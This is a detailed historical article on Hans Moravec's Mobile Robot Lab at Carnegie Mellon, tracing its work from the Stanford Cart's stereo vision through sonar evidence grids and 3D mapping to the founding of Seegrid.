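# Hans Moravec's Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon, 1980 to 2005

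## What was the Mobile Robot Lab, and what problem did it begin with?

The Mobile Robot Laboratory was a research group in the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), in Pittsburgh. Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist, directed it from 1980 to 2005. Throughout, he worked on getting a machine to cross an ordinary cluttered room, and then go down the corridor, without hitting anything or losing track of where it was. Factories had used driverless carts since the 1950s, but those followed wires buried in the floor. Moravec wanted free ranging, meaning reliable travel through a place without installed wires, markers or a programmed route. The work led to a company, Seegrid, in 2003, and contributed to two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), in which Moravec forecast machines as capable as people.

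According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *History of the Robotics Institute*, the institute opened in October 1979 with five million dollars over five years from the engineering company Westinghouse and a commitment from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. Moravec joined as a research scientist in 1980, became a research professor in 1995 and moved to an adjunct post in 2005, according to the curriculum vitae on the institute's *Hans P. Moravec* page. The CMU Mobile Robot Laboratory's annual report, *Autonomous Mobile Robots* (1986), dates the lab's start to 1981, when its first contract began.

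The Office of Naval Research funded that contract and provided most of the lab's early money, $3.7 million in three grants between 1981 and 1995. The first grant, shared with the computer scientist Raj Reddy, was officially for underwater robots, though the lab developed the technology on land. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid $2 million from 1985 for a road-following project run jointly with Takeo Kanade, and another $970,000 from 1999 for 3D mapping. Denning Mobile Robotics, a start-up that Moravec had joined as a founder, paid only $150,000, for work on sonar, but that work led the lab toward evidence grids, the maps that later replaced the method described below.

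Four of Moravec's doctoral students come up repeatedly in the lab's history. Chuck Thorpe (who finished in 1984) and Larry Matthies (1989) rebuilt the vision programs. Alberto Elfes (1989) wrote his thesis on evidence grids. Martin Martin (2001) worked on the grids and on the simulated evolution of robot perception.

### How the Stanford Cart found its way

The lab's first method came from Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Moravec had spent the 1970s trying to make a robot called the Cart drive by sight. Mechanical engineers had built the Cart in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. It was battered when Moravec got it, with a television camera on top and a radio link to a mainframe computer that did all the calculation. The mainframe ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), the measure of computer speed Moravec used.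 An instruction is a step such as adding two numbers. In a letter to possible business partners, Moravec (2002) put that year's laptops at 1,000 MIPS.

The Cart measured distance by stereo vision. It photographed a feature from different positions and measured how far the feature shifted between the images. Distance is inversely proportional to this shift, so a nearby chair leg shifts a lot and a distant wall hardly at all. The program could place a feature only to about the nearest pixel, which caused an error in the measured distance. That error shrinks as the camera positions move further apart.

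At first Moravec relied on the Cart's own forward motion to supply the different positions. His doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), reported that enough bad matches slipped through to give the wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. That was too unreliable for a 20-metre course, which took at least twenty steps. The chance of getting twenty steps right in a row is about 12% if each is right 90% of the time, and about 1% if each is right 80% of the time.

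Moravec got the idea for a solution from lizards he kept in a terrarium. Before pouncing on a fly, a lizard would fix one eye on it and sway its head from side to side. Moravec built a motorised slide that moved the Cart's camera in much the same way along a 52 cm track, and the camera took nine pictures, 6.5 cm apart.

A program called the interest operator then picked about 30 small patches from the middle picture that were distinctive enough to find again in another image. For each small square window, it added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in four directions (horizontal, vertical and both diagonals) and used the smallest of the four sums as the window's score. The score is low for a blank area, which varies little in any direction, and for a plain edge, which varies little along its length, so one stretch looks like the next. Only something like a corner, which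 varies in all four directions, scores high. The operator chose windows that outscored their neighbours, which spread its choices across the picture instead of clustering them on one busy object.

Next a program called the correlator searched for each patch in the other eight pictures. It found the best match in a heavily shrunken copy, then worked up to full resolution, each time searching only the area indicated by the previous match. It was often wrong, but Moravec explained in the thesis that the number of pictures made up for the errors. Nine pictures make 36 possible pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate of the distance. The program entered every estimate on a chart as a small bell curve, narrow for pairs taken far apart and eight times broader for pairs taken side by side. Estimates from correct matches piled up in one place, while the wrong ones scattered. Two or three correct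 matches out of eight were usually enough to produce a clear peak, and if no peak was high enough, the program dropped the patch.

The result was a map of a few dozen points in space. To plan a route, the program treated each point as a ball as large as the uncertainty in its position, and projected the balls onto the floor as circles. It treated the Cart, which was one metre square, as a circle three metres across, which left a good margin. The shortest path past a set of circles follows the line of a string pulled tight between them, with straight stretches joined by arcs. The program calculated that path, sent motor commands for the first 75 cm of it, and then stopped the Cart for another nine pictures.

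Then the program had to work out where the Cart had gone. The motors could be off by about 20% even in good conditions, so it relied mostly on the pictures. It searched for its old patches in the new middle picture, measured their distances again, and removed the bad matches. Because chairs and walls stay put, the distance between any two features should be the same before and after the move. The program compared every pair, deleted the point that disagreed most with the others, and repeated this until ranging error alone could explain the remaining disagreements. Typically 10 to 20 points survived. The program looked for the single shift and rotation that would carry their old positions onto the new ones, and it kept only these points in the map permanently.

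### The runs of 1979

Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes, about a third of it spent getting clean pictures out of a bad video system, so a course of about 20 metres took some five hours. Moravec's 2002 letter gives the course as 30 metres, but the thesis and *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) both give 20. Only 20 metres fits the speed he recorded at the time, which was 3 to 5 metres an hour.

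Moravec had about a week of serious testing before the Stanford laboratory moved out of its building, and the mainframe was free enough only between 2 and 6 a.m. on some nights and on some weekend mornings. He recorded three full runs and two false starts. Both full indoor runs went nearly perfectly. In one, the Cart wove around a chair and two cardboard obstacles until it met a cluttered wall. In the other, it was lining up for a very narrow gap when the battery ran low.

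The false starts happened because Moravec had made some of the obstacles out of clean white cardboard, to look like the trees and rocks in a computer drawing program, and the interest operator found almost no features on them to track. The program missed these obstacles about half the time, but it never missed a chair. Shakey, an earlier robot from the research institute SRI, had the opposite limitation, since it could work only among plain, uniformly coloured blocks. The Cart's weakness was probably less of a problem for a machine meant for real rooms, though real rooms also have a lot of blank white surfaces.

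The Cart did worse outdoors. At almost every step the program underestimated how far the Cart had moved, so obstacles it saw again later went into the map a second time, in a different place, until they blocked a path that was actually clear. Moravec restarted the program to wipe the map, but it then failed to detect a cardboard icosahedron four metres ahead, and the Cart ran into it. The Cart's slowness added to the problem, because shadows could move by half a metre between steps, and the interest operator tended to pick their sharp edges.

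### Pluto and Neptune

At CMU, Moravec could have continued with a sturdier Cart, but he found the prospect dull. In *The CMU Rover*, Moravec (1982) announced a more ambitious robot that would continue the visual navigation work and also support research on control, planning and much else. The Rover, later named Pluto, was a cylinder a metre tall and 55 cm across, weighing 90 kg. Its three wheel assemblies could each steer and drive independently, so it could move in any direction while turning. The base was meant to be agile enough to serve one day as the shoulder of a robot arm, and the lab planned to have the robot open office doors. Moravec also hoped that a remote computer with a fast add-on processor would run the Cart's method at least ten times as quickly.

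Pluto did none of this, and it shook when it moved. The first version burned out about one transistor for every half hour it ran, and it kept breaking the glass disks that measured the rotation of its motor shafts. The lab fixed the transistors and mostly fixed the disks, which exposed a deeper problem. A body on a floor can only move forwards or backwards, move sideways, and turn. Pluto used six motors to control those three motions, each with its own feedback loop, and any small disagreement between them made the wheels pull against one another. The project's most useful result was probably this diagnosis, which Moravec (1984), in *Three Degrees for a Mobile Robot*, credited to Pat Muir, a student who later wrote a thesis on controlling wheeled robots. In the same paper, Moravec called it "a strategic error" to have made the vision research wait for the clever wheel design.

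Its replacement, Neptune, was a very simple tricycle robot that received power and commands through a cable. Its motors ran at a speed fixed by the mains frequency, so there were no feedback loops that could fail. It was fully working three months after the lab started on it and stayed in use for more than six years, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Neptune Mobile Robot* page. It carried two fixed cameras and, later, a ring of 24 sonar sensors.

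### Faster programs, same fault

While Pluto shook, Thorpe and Matthies had been improving the stereo program on stored images, and Neptune gave them a robot to run it on. They reduced the work mainly by using two pictures per stop instead of nine. This removed the redundancy that had made the Cart's distances trustworthy, so they had to restore reliability by narrowing the search for matching features. If the relative position and angle of two cameras are known exactly, a patch seen by one can lie only along a certain line in the other's picture, and if nothing is closer than 1.5 metres, only on part of that line. A rough estimate of how far the robot had just moved similarly narrowed the search for features it had already seen. With all of these limits, the CMU Mobile Robot Laboratory found two cameras as good as the old nine images, both in the share of features matched correctly and in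 the accuracy of the estimated motion.

Improving the interest operator mattered much less. In *An Analysis of Interest Operators for FIDO*, Thorpe (1983) identified the flaws in a simple operator and built an improved one, but the two performed almost identically. In later tests at the lab, Moravec's original operator did slightly better than its rivals and only slightly worse than patches chosen by hand.

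By 1985 the fastest version needed 30 to 60 seconds of computing for each one-metre step on a 1 MIPS machine. The Cart's mainframe had also run at about 1 MIPS, so nearly all of the speedup came from better programming. Actual driving was slower. One version used 35 seconds of processor time per step, but each step took three to four minutes. Neptune could still cross a large room in under an hour.

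It could also still get lost. Moravec (1996) wrote in *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* that the successive stereo programs grew faster and more accurate but kept one "brittle failure mode". After roughly 100 metres of travel, a chance cluster of matching errors would get past the consistency checks and send the robot the wrong way. That distance may be too high for the Cart, whose three full runs in 1979 totalled only about 60 metres and included one bad case of disorientation. According to a later figure caption on a CMU Robotics Institute page, the Cart blundered "every few tens of meters".

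The weak point was the check on distances between features. It first discarded the matches that disagreed with nearly all the others, which were usually the wrong ones. But in poor light, or in front of something bland, the program might find only a handful of its old features. A few wrong matches that happened to agree with one another could then outnumber the right ones and cause the program to discard them. A moving shadow could plausibly cause this, since points along its edge shift together and so keep their distances from each other. In his thesis, Moravec thought he had more or less dealt with the problem. He added the Cart's predicted movement to the check as one extra, heavily weighted point, and almost all of the position errors disappeared on the stored pictures from the outdoor run. He wrote that, in retrospect, the confusion might count as "a trivial bug". He had no room to try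 the change on a moving Cart, and his later account suggests that the bug was not trivial.

Greater speed did not help either, because the number of mistakes depended on the distance travelled. The Cart made one serious mistake every 100 metres, which at its pace meant about one a day. At the same rate per metre, a robot covering a metre every 30 seconds would make one in under an hour, and a robot moving at walking speed would make one in a minute or two.

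## How did evidence grids make useful maps from poor sensors?

In 1983, the lab found a way around the failures of its stereo programs while working with a much cheaper sensor. Denning Mobile Robotics wanted its robots to navigate with the sonar rangefinder that Polaroid used to focus its cameras. *Robot Evidence Grids* (Martin and Moravec, 1996) traces the invention of the evidence grid to the Denning contract. Moravec and Elfes described the method in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (1984), which they wrote in July 1984 and published at a robotics conference in St. Louis in March 1985. Later papers also call the evidence grid a certainty grid or an occupancy grid.

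A Polaroid unit sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the nearest echo. It measures distance to about 1%, at ranges from 0.9 to 35 feet (0.3 to 10.7 metres), but it hardly measures direction, because the beam is about 30 degrees wide and the echo could have come from anywhere across it. At three metres, the beam spans an arc about a metre and a half long, enough to cover a doorway and some of the wall on either side. A sonar echo therefore could not supply the points that the Cart's method needed.

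The new method mapped "locations rather than objects", in the words of Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*. The program divided the floor into square cells and accumulated evidence that each was occupied or empty. Such a map can use a vague reading by adding a little evidence to many cells at once. The reading also provides evidence of empty space, because the echo came from the nearest object in the beam, so the wedge of space in front of that object is probably clear. When the robot moves and takes another reading, the new clear wedge overlaps the arc where the first reading placed the object and rules out part of it.

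The Cart had already used a small grid of this kind. In *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1988) pointed out that its program accumulated 36 distance estimates in a row of 1,000 cells, and that this was the program's most error-tolerant step. The other steps tolerated errors less well because they worked with single points.

### The 1985 algorithm

The program first cleaned up the readings. It discarded those close to the sensor's maximum range, which often came from sound glancing off a surface, and those below the minimum, which were usually glitches. It averaged repeated readings from the same sensor, or kept two averages if the readings fell into two clusters, as happens when the beam hits objects at different distances.

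It then split the beam into two regions. If the measured distance is R and the sensor's typical error is ε, the empty region runs from the sensor's minimum range, Rmin, out to R − ε. The program's confidence that a point in this region is empty is the product of two factors:

- Distance: 1 − ((d − Rmin) / (R − ε − Rmin))², where d is the point's distance from the sensor. This falls from 1 close to the sensor to 0 just short of the echo.
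- Angle: 1 − (2θ/ω)², where θ is the point's angle from the centre line and ω is the full width of the beam. This falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 at the edge.

A point halfway out and halfway to the edge gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The occupied region is the thin arc from R − ε to R + ε. Its angle factor is the same, and its distance factor, 1 − ((d − R)/ε)², peaks at R.

The two regions need different treatment because the whole wedge is probably empty, but only part of the arc is occupied. The program therefore kept two numbers for each cell, Emp and Occ, both starting at 0. In the formulas below, emp and occ are the values a single reading gives the cell.

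The "enhance" step combines the evidence that a cell is empty. Each reading changes the cell's emptiness value from Emp to Emp + emp − Emp × emp, where emp is the value from that reading. If two readings give a cell 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. More readings push the value towards 1 but never past it.

After all the readings have gone through that step, "cancel" changes each occ to occ × (1 − Emp), which shrinks it wherever other readings found empty space. "Normalize" then divides each occ by the sum along its arc so the values add up to 1, since the echo must have come from somewhere on the arc. The enhance formula adds these values to the map by changing Occ to Occ + occ − Occ × occ. Finally, "threshold" gives each cell the value Occ if Occ is at least as large as Emp, and −Emp otherwise.

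Suppose an echo gives 0.6 to each of three cells, and other readings have already made cell A 0.7 empty:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness so far | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo spread over the arc | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After cancel | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After normalize | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| After threshold | −0.7 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The evidence has shifted from A to B and C. If another echo from a different position also gives B 0.43, B rises to 0.68.

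Normalizing can turn repeated false echoes into an obstacle on the map. If all three cells were already 0.9 empty, the echo would almost certainly be false. Cancelling would cut each cell's Occ value to 0.06, but normalizing would raise it again to 0.33. After one such echo, thresholding would still mark the cells empty, because 0.33 is less than 0.9. Six of them in the same place would bring Occ to 0.91, and the map would show an obstacle.

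### Neptune crosses the room

For the test, Neptune carried a ring of 24 Polaroid units, 15 degrees apart and 31 inches (79 cm) above the floor. It stopped about every metre, added a new set of readings to a map of six-inch (15 cm) cells, and planned its next move with a program by Thorpe that worked directly on the grid. It crossed the lab's cluttered 30 by 15 foot room (about 9 by 4.5 metres) with less than a minute of computing, as much as the stereo program of the time needed for a step or two.

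A few hundred readings, which took under a second to process, were typically enough to map 1,000 square feet and place the objects in it to better than a foot. Moravec and Elfes explained that so few readings could be enough because the program has to locate the boundaries, and a map of that size may contain only about 100 feet of them.

According to Martin and Moravec, the first grid program succeeded every time. Moravec and Blackwell (1991), in *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, called the failure rate "vanishingly small", but gave no count of runs. A nine-metre room is also a weak test, since even the stereo programs typically went about 100 metres between serious errors. Denning's robots provided better evidence, as Moravec reported that they repeated long routes for hours with people milling about them. But they could correct their position by matching maps, which Neptune could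 not do in the 1984 test. Neptune relied on dead reckoning, estimating its position by adding up its own movements, so its errors accumulated.

### Matching one map to another

In map matching, a form of localization, the robot builds a new map of its surroundings, and the program shifts and rotates it over an older map until the two agree. To score each trial position, the program multiplies the values of overlapping cells and adds up the products. Occupied cells have positive values, empty cells have negative values, and unknown cells are zero, so pairs that match raise the score, pairs that conflict lower it, and pairs with an unknown cell have no effect.

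Trying every position this way was far too slow. For maps n cells on a side, each trial takes about n² multiplications, and there are about n³ combinations of sideways shift, vertical shift and rotation to try, so the work grows as n⁵. With n at 50, it could take much of an hour on the lab's VAX computer. Moravec and Elfes reduced this to a few minutes by comparing only the occupied cells, since a typical map has only about n of them. They then got it below a second by matching shrunken copies of the maps first, as the Cart's correlator had done with pictures. At each finer scale, the program had to try only about three values for each shift and for the rotation, or about 27 combinations.

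The matcher still failed on raw maps. A wall might appear as a thin band of occupied cells, and two maps of the same room might place that band several cells apart, so the bands did not overlap. Blurring the maps fixed this. A map from 100 readings needed a blur of about two feet, and one from 200 readings needed one foot. The program could then match maps of about 3,000 cells, made from 200 well-spaced readings, with an accuracy of about six inches and three degrees.

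Even a three-degree heading error puts a robot half a metre off course after ten metres, so the robot has to match maps often. Denning's robots paused at key intersections for three seconds to build a map and another three to match it. A later version of the matcher fitted a curve to the scores around the best position and was usually accurate to within a quarter of a cell in controlled tests.

### One probability per cell

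Moravec called the early updating formulas "ad hoc", and the lab found them hard to extend because it had no theory to reason from. Ken Stewart, at MIT and Woods Hole, had meanwhile mapped the seabed with sonar using only one number per cell. Elfes worked out a probabilistic version in his 1989 thesis and summarised it in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) and *Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013), an overview that dates from about 1990 but appeared online later.

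In this version each cell holds the probability p that it is occupied, starting at 0.5. The program updates p after each reading using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence. It multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the chance of getting that reading if the cell is occupied divided by the chance of getting it if the cell is empty. The sensor model is the table of these ratios for every possible reading and every position relative to the sensor. If the program stores log-odds, the multiplication becomes an addition, and the values in the sensor model fit into eight-bit integers.

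The same rule combines two separate estimates P₁ and P₂ into P₁P₂ / (P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)). A reading of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, so three independent readings of 0.6 give combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, or a probability of 0.77. A reading of 0.4 cancels one of 0.6, and a reading of 0.5 changes nothing.

The maps hardly improved, and Martin and Moravec saw no significant difference in performance. Using one number per cell was slightly worse in one respect, because a cell with contradictory evidence and a cell the robot had never observed both end up near 0.5. With two numbers, the first had two high values and the second had two zeros.

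Evidence grids made other problems easier. To combine sensors, a program adds their log-odds. Matthies and Elfes did this with Neptune's sonar and cameras. In one case the sonar detected the edge of a barrel that the cameras had missed against a similar background, and in another the cameras cleared an area that the sonar had marked as occupied. To allow for drift, the program can blur the old map a little after each move, so that the robot's immediate surroundings stay sharp while places it left long ago fade. A route planner can weigh a path's collision risk against its length without deciding whether any cell is definitely full.

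### When the errors agree

The probabilistic version depends on two assumptions of independence. One is that whether a cell is occupied is unrelated to whether its neighbours are. This is false for a wall, but without it the program would have to consider every possible map, and a grid of 50 by 50 cells has 2²⁵⁰⁰ of them. Elfes defended the assumption mainly by arguing that the resulting maps were good enough for the robots' tasks, and accepted that recovering precise shapes would need a better method.

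The more serious assumption is that errors in different readings are independent. Moravec and Blackwell wrote that the lab "dangerously" assumed this. Ten readings of 0.6 combine to 0.98, which is correct if they are independent. If they all repeat one misleading echo, the map shows something false as almost certain. The stereo programs had failed in much the same way when a few wrong matches happened to agree.

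In the cluttered lab, surfaces faced in all directions, so most echoes came straight back to the robot. The corridor outside had smooth painted walls, which reflect ultrasound as a mirror reflects light. A beam that strikes such a wall at a slant bounces away and returns late, after hitting something else, or not at all. The robot then measures a distance that is much too long, and it keeps making the same kind of error as it moves along the wall. In the resulting maps, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models*, the walls seemed invisible, and strong echoes from the corners of door frames spread into empty space.

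The lab had based its sensor model on Polaroid's technical specifications. Moravec and Blackwell instead had a program learn one from readings taken in a corridor. They sent Uranus, the lab's third robot, down a stretch 28 feet long and 4 feet wide (8.5 by 1.2 metres), taking 24 readings at every foot. In *2D sonar occupancy grid*, a figure from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) counts 624 readings, more than half of them too long or missing. Moravec and Blackwell count 648, and the difference of 24 equals the readings from one stop. They estimated that about seven readings in eight struck the walls at glancing angles.

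Nine numbers controlled the shape of the sensor model. They set how strongly a reading counted as evidence of empty or occupied space, how wide the beam was, how uncertain the distance was, and how all of this changed with range. The program adjusted the numbers, built a map from the corridor readings, and compared it with a correct map the researchers had made by hand. Each cell scored 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the two maps agreed there. A cell scored 1 if it was certain and right, 0 if it was left at a probability of 0.5, and about −32 at worst if it was certain and wrong.

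A perfect map would have scored 578 and a completely undecided one 0. The old sensor model scored far below 0, so its map was worse than having none. The best learned model, found after several weeks of searching on a workstation and several more days on a parallel computer, scored 424. Moravec and Blackwell judged its map easily good enough for most navigation.

This was a generous test, since the program had learned from the same readings used to calculate the score. A learned model also worked on new data. Carnegie Mellon University shows the map from a longer run, which a workstation could process in real time. The corridor is clear but curved, because nothing had corrected the robot's drift. High scores could also be misleading. Martin and Moravec describe a later model with 21 adjustable numbers that scored 551, yet its map marked places the sonar could not reach as occupied or empty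 instead of unknown. The scoring ignored those cells, so these mistakes did not lower the score.

Learning made each reading count for less, although the errors were still not independent. If a misleading echo counts as 0.52 instead of 0.6, ten repeats bring a cell only to 0.69. But three good readings then bring it only to 0.56. The same trade-off appeared when Moravec and Blackwell tried the corridor model in a simulated version of the cluttered lab. The map had fewer false features than the old model's, but it left places far from the robot's path undecided.

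Ryohei Takada tried to deal with the cause by having each cell store the probabilities of surfaces at 8 or 16 different angles, so that the program could allow for glancing beams failing. This did not significantly improve the best score. In 1996 Martin and Moravec still listed systematic errors as an open problem, along with how a robot that has gone round a loop of corridors can tell that it is back where it started.

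Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought that robots could do without such maps because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can keep sensing it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) described a sonar robot called Allen that treated every echo as a push away from its source, and so avoided both furniture and people. Martin and Moravec agreed that fast reactions were useful, but objected that a robot that relies on them alone can get trapped by an unlucky arrangement of obstacles and go round in circles.

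By 1990, robots using grids with learned sensor models failed about once every 1,000 metres, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*. The round figure is probably a rough estimate, but it is ten times the distance the stereo programs managed. At walking pace, a robot would still fail every ten to fifteen minutes.

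## How did the lab reach 3D maps, and what did Seegrid make of them?

Robots with flat evidence grids worked well enough for research but not well enough to sell. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) recalled that customers routinely rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got lost, wedged themselves in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. Customers forgave such failures if the robot had first run for six months without trouble. His estimates of how long a robot could manage with a flat map ranged from hours to days.

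Flat grids caused trouble partly because they merge everything above a patch of floor into one cell. A table has four thin legs at one height and a solid top at another, so a robot that senses only at leg height may plan a path into the tabletop. AFCEA's *Mobile Robots Learn Self-Reliance* describes sonar robots with flat maps getting caught under a potted palm. Smaller cells do not help much, because surfaces at different heights are in slightly different places. Moravec saw little benefit in flat cells smaller than about 10 cm, whereas a 3D map could usefully go down to 1 cm.

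Flat maps also contain too little detail to tell places apart. One stretch of corridor looks much like another, so a program can match a new map to the wrong part of an old one.

The obstacle to 3D maps was the computing they required. The lab's flat grids had a few thousand cells, typically 64 by 64. A 3D grid of a similar area, with finer cells, would have several million and would need far more sensor readings to fill them. Moravec therefore expected 3D to take about a thousand times more computing. The proposal *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing* gives his early estimates as 10 MIPS for flat maps and 10,000 MIPS for 3D, at a time when a good workstation ran at 20 or 30.

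### The 1992 program

In October 1991, Moravec began a sabbatical year at the manufacturer Thinking Machines, expecting to need one of its supercomputers. After seven months of programming, his code ran on an ordinary workstation, about 100 times faster than he had thought possible.

The program's one job was to add the evidence from a single sensor reading to a 3D grid. Each cell stored its log-odds as an integer, so changing a cell took only an addition. The slow part was working out which number to add to which cell. The obvious method was to store each sensor pattern as a small 3D block, rotate it to match the sensor's direction, and add it to the map. Moravec estimated that this would easily take ten times as much computation as the method he found, because rotating a block means calculating a new position for every cell in it.

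Most sensors give roughly the same evidence all the way round their line of sight, so his program could store a flat pattern with two coordinates, the distance d along the line of sight and the distance r out from it. Sweeping this pattern around the line of sight produces the full 3D shape.

The program then treated the map as a stack of flat layers. The swept shape cuts each layer in an ellipse. If the program measures positions from the centre of each ellipse, a cell in the same position has the same r in every layer, and its d grows by a fixed amount from one layer to the next. For a beam tilted at 45 degrees, that amount is about 1.41 cell widths. The program could therefore work out a table of addresses for one ellipse and reuse it for all the others. Updating a cell then took ten simple operations.

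The evidence from a reading usually fills a cone, which takes up about a quarter of the box around it. Sorting the address table by r let the program stop at the edge of the cone, which made it four times faster. A better compiler, which translated the code into more efficient machine instructions, made it another 2.5 times faster. Together with the tenfold speedup in handling rotation, these gains account for the factor of 100.

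On a 25 MIPS workstation, the program could add about 200 wide sonar beams or 4,000 narrow stereo rays per second to a grid of two million cells.

### Stereo vision returns

The lab now had a fast way to fill a 3D grid but nothing that could supply enough data. Moravec chose cameras because he expected them to be the cheapest source for mass-market robots. He wrote the stereo program in 1996 during a second sabbatical, at the carmaker Daimler-Benz's research laboratory in Berlin.

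The stereo system used two cameras mounted side by side, 15.6 cm apart. Moravec first pointed them at a chart of black spots, and a calibration program compared the spots in the pictures with their true layout to correct for lens distortion. This correction meant that the stereo program had to search for each feature from one picture along only one row of the other.

The interest operator picked about 2,500 patches from each pair of pictures, compared with about 30 for the Cart's. The program measured how well each patch matched every position in the search range. The lab's earlier two-camera programs had to choose one match, but this one could keep up to four, each implying a different distance. It gave each candidate a weight of exp(−m/C), where m is the typical difference in brightness between the two patches and C is a constant of about 0.5 to 2 grey levels. It then divided the weights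 by their total so that they added up to 1. With C at 1, two candidates with differences of 2 and 3 grey levels would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

For every candidate, the program added two rays of evidence to the grid, one from each camera, that met at the feature's supposed position. Each ray carried evidence of empty space along its length and stronger evidence of an object at its end. The evidence of an object covered the range of distances that a one-pixel matching error could produce. The program scaled the whole ray by the candidate's weight.

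Keeping several candidates made the program much more tolerant of ambiguity. In one test picture, the black edge of an office chair closely matched at least four places. The grid could accept evidence for all four because views from other positions would tend to reinforce only the true one, as with the Cart's nine pictures. Moravec reported that 20 to 50% of the stereo distances were wrong, yet the maps came out clear.

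The grid had 256 by 256 by 64 cells and covered a space 6 metres square and 2 metres high. Processing each pair of pictures took less than five seconds on a 100 MIPS workstation. The map of an office had about 90,000 occupied cells, 1.5 million empty ones and 2.5 million unknown. Moravec compared the view on screen to a doll's house, and it showed details as small as the curve of a chair's armrests. A wrinkled raincoat came out especially well. Plain walls and doors showed up only sparsely, and horizontal edges such as shelves were missing because a patch on a horizontal edge looks the same all along the row.

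People took these pictures with cameras they carried around on a tripod, not on a robot. They took 20 pairs in the office and 59 in a larger laboratory. Moravec judged the results "abundantly adequate" for very reliable navigation, but he based this on how the maps looked. His hosts at Daimler-Benz later used the program to drive a robot around office corridors, and his own lab used it to drive one for short distances. He gave no distances or failure rates for either.

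### Learning from colour

Other contracts then took up most of Moravec's time until June 1999, when the $970,000 DARPA project began. He planned to spend the first year on better maps, the second on navigation and recognising objects, and an optional third on demonstrating delivery, cleaning and patrol.

Moravec had set the strengths of the evidence rays by hand and wanted a program to learn better ones. When the lab did this for sonar, it scored each map against a correct one the researchers had made by hand. Nobody could make such a map by hand for a room with thousands of details a few centimetres across, so Moravec used photographs of the room instead.

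The learning program projected the colours in each photograph onto the occupied cells that should be visible from that camera position. If a cell is part of a red chair, it receives red from every direction. If the space is actually empty, each camera sees a different piece of background through it, so the colours differ. A missing cell also makes the colours differ, because its colour lands on whatever is behind it. The program therefore adjusted the sensor model to reduce the average variance of the colours within each cell. The test is probably weakest in front of a plain white wall, where a false cell would look white from everywhere.

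At first the program could score well with bad maps. In *DARPA MARS program research progress*, the first of several reports with that title cited here, Moravec (2000) described a grid that scored excellently despite having lost most of the scene. The colours of the missing objects had no cells to land on, so they did not lower the score. Moravec fixed this by surrounding the grid with a layer of "Sky" cells, which caught the stray colours and counted towards the score.

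The best settings then treated every unobserved cell as occupied until the evidence showed it was empty. This helped, because shelves that the two cameras could not detect appeared by elimination. But Moravec reported in July 2001 that when the program had more settings to adjust, it filled a metre or two of space behind every detected point. The maps looked right from the cameras' positions but had a metre of rough clutter behind every object.

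Moravec thought the old pictures were largely to blame, and in May 2001 the lab collected over 600 new ones. It used three cameras arranged in a triangle, which could measure edges running in any direction. A light threw a mottled pattern onto blank walls. The lab set the cameras at carefully measured positions along a 10-metre L-shaped course decorated with plants, mannequins and furniture. The program used the patterned pictures to measure distance and the plain ones for colour. Two overhead photographs helped expose clutter hidden behind objects.

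At first, fewer than half of the distances were correct because the calibration was off by a pixel or two. This error mattered more with three cameras because the matches in two different pictures had to line up. Searching two pixels to either side solved most of the problem and raised the share of correct distances to about 90%. The distances came from up to 10,000 patches per view, and Moravec reported in February 2002 that processing each view took 11 seconds on a 1,000 MHz computer.

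The new map had 32 million cells, and many views of it could pass for photographs. It looked best from knee height, where the cameras had been, and ragged from eye height. Where a near corner partly hid a far wall, the program still often placed the surface at a distance between the two. This put a false obstacle in the open hallway, which could have been a serious error for a robot.

The project still had not reached autonomous driving. For Moravec's September 2002 report, a borrowed robot took more than 400 pictures along a path arranged in advance. Scott Crosby, a programmer on the project, had written software that could locate a new view in the map to within a few millimetres in under a second. The result was promising, but he had tested the software on shifted copies of the existing map data, which is easier than matching pictures from a second trip. In February, Moravec had estimated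 that about half the agenda was done and that the rest would take two or three years.

That September, Moravec also wrote to possible business partners that the mapmaking was "more than good enough for long-term free ranging". The maps made this plausible, but he had no long drives to support it. He also gave a processing time of about one second per view with 1,000 MIPS and optimized code, though the working program had taken 11 seconds in February.

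### From Denning to Seegrid

Moravec had already worked with one robot company, Denning Mobile Robotics, which he joined despite thinking it premature. It operated from 1983 to 1995 and built several dozen robots for security, transport, cleaning and research, priced at around $50,000 each, but never became profitable. Its competitors also needed experts to install their robots, and none sold more than a few dozen in a decade. The most successful service robot was Bell and Howell's Mailmobile, which followed an invisible track sprayed on office floors. About 3,000 were sold.

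Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid on 20 February 2003, as Moravec (2003) announced in *Research Background*. Their planned first product was a light cart that a customer would push once through a building, stopping to name the important places. The cart would then plan its own safe routes between them.

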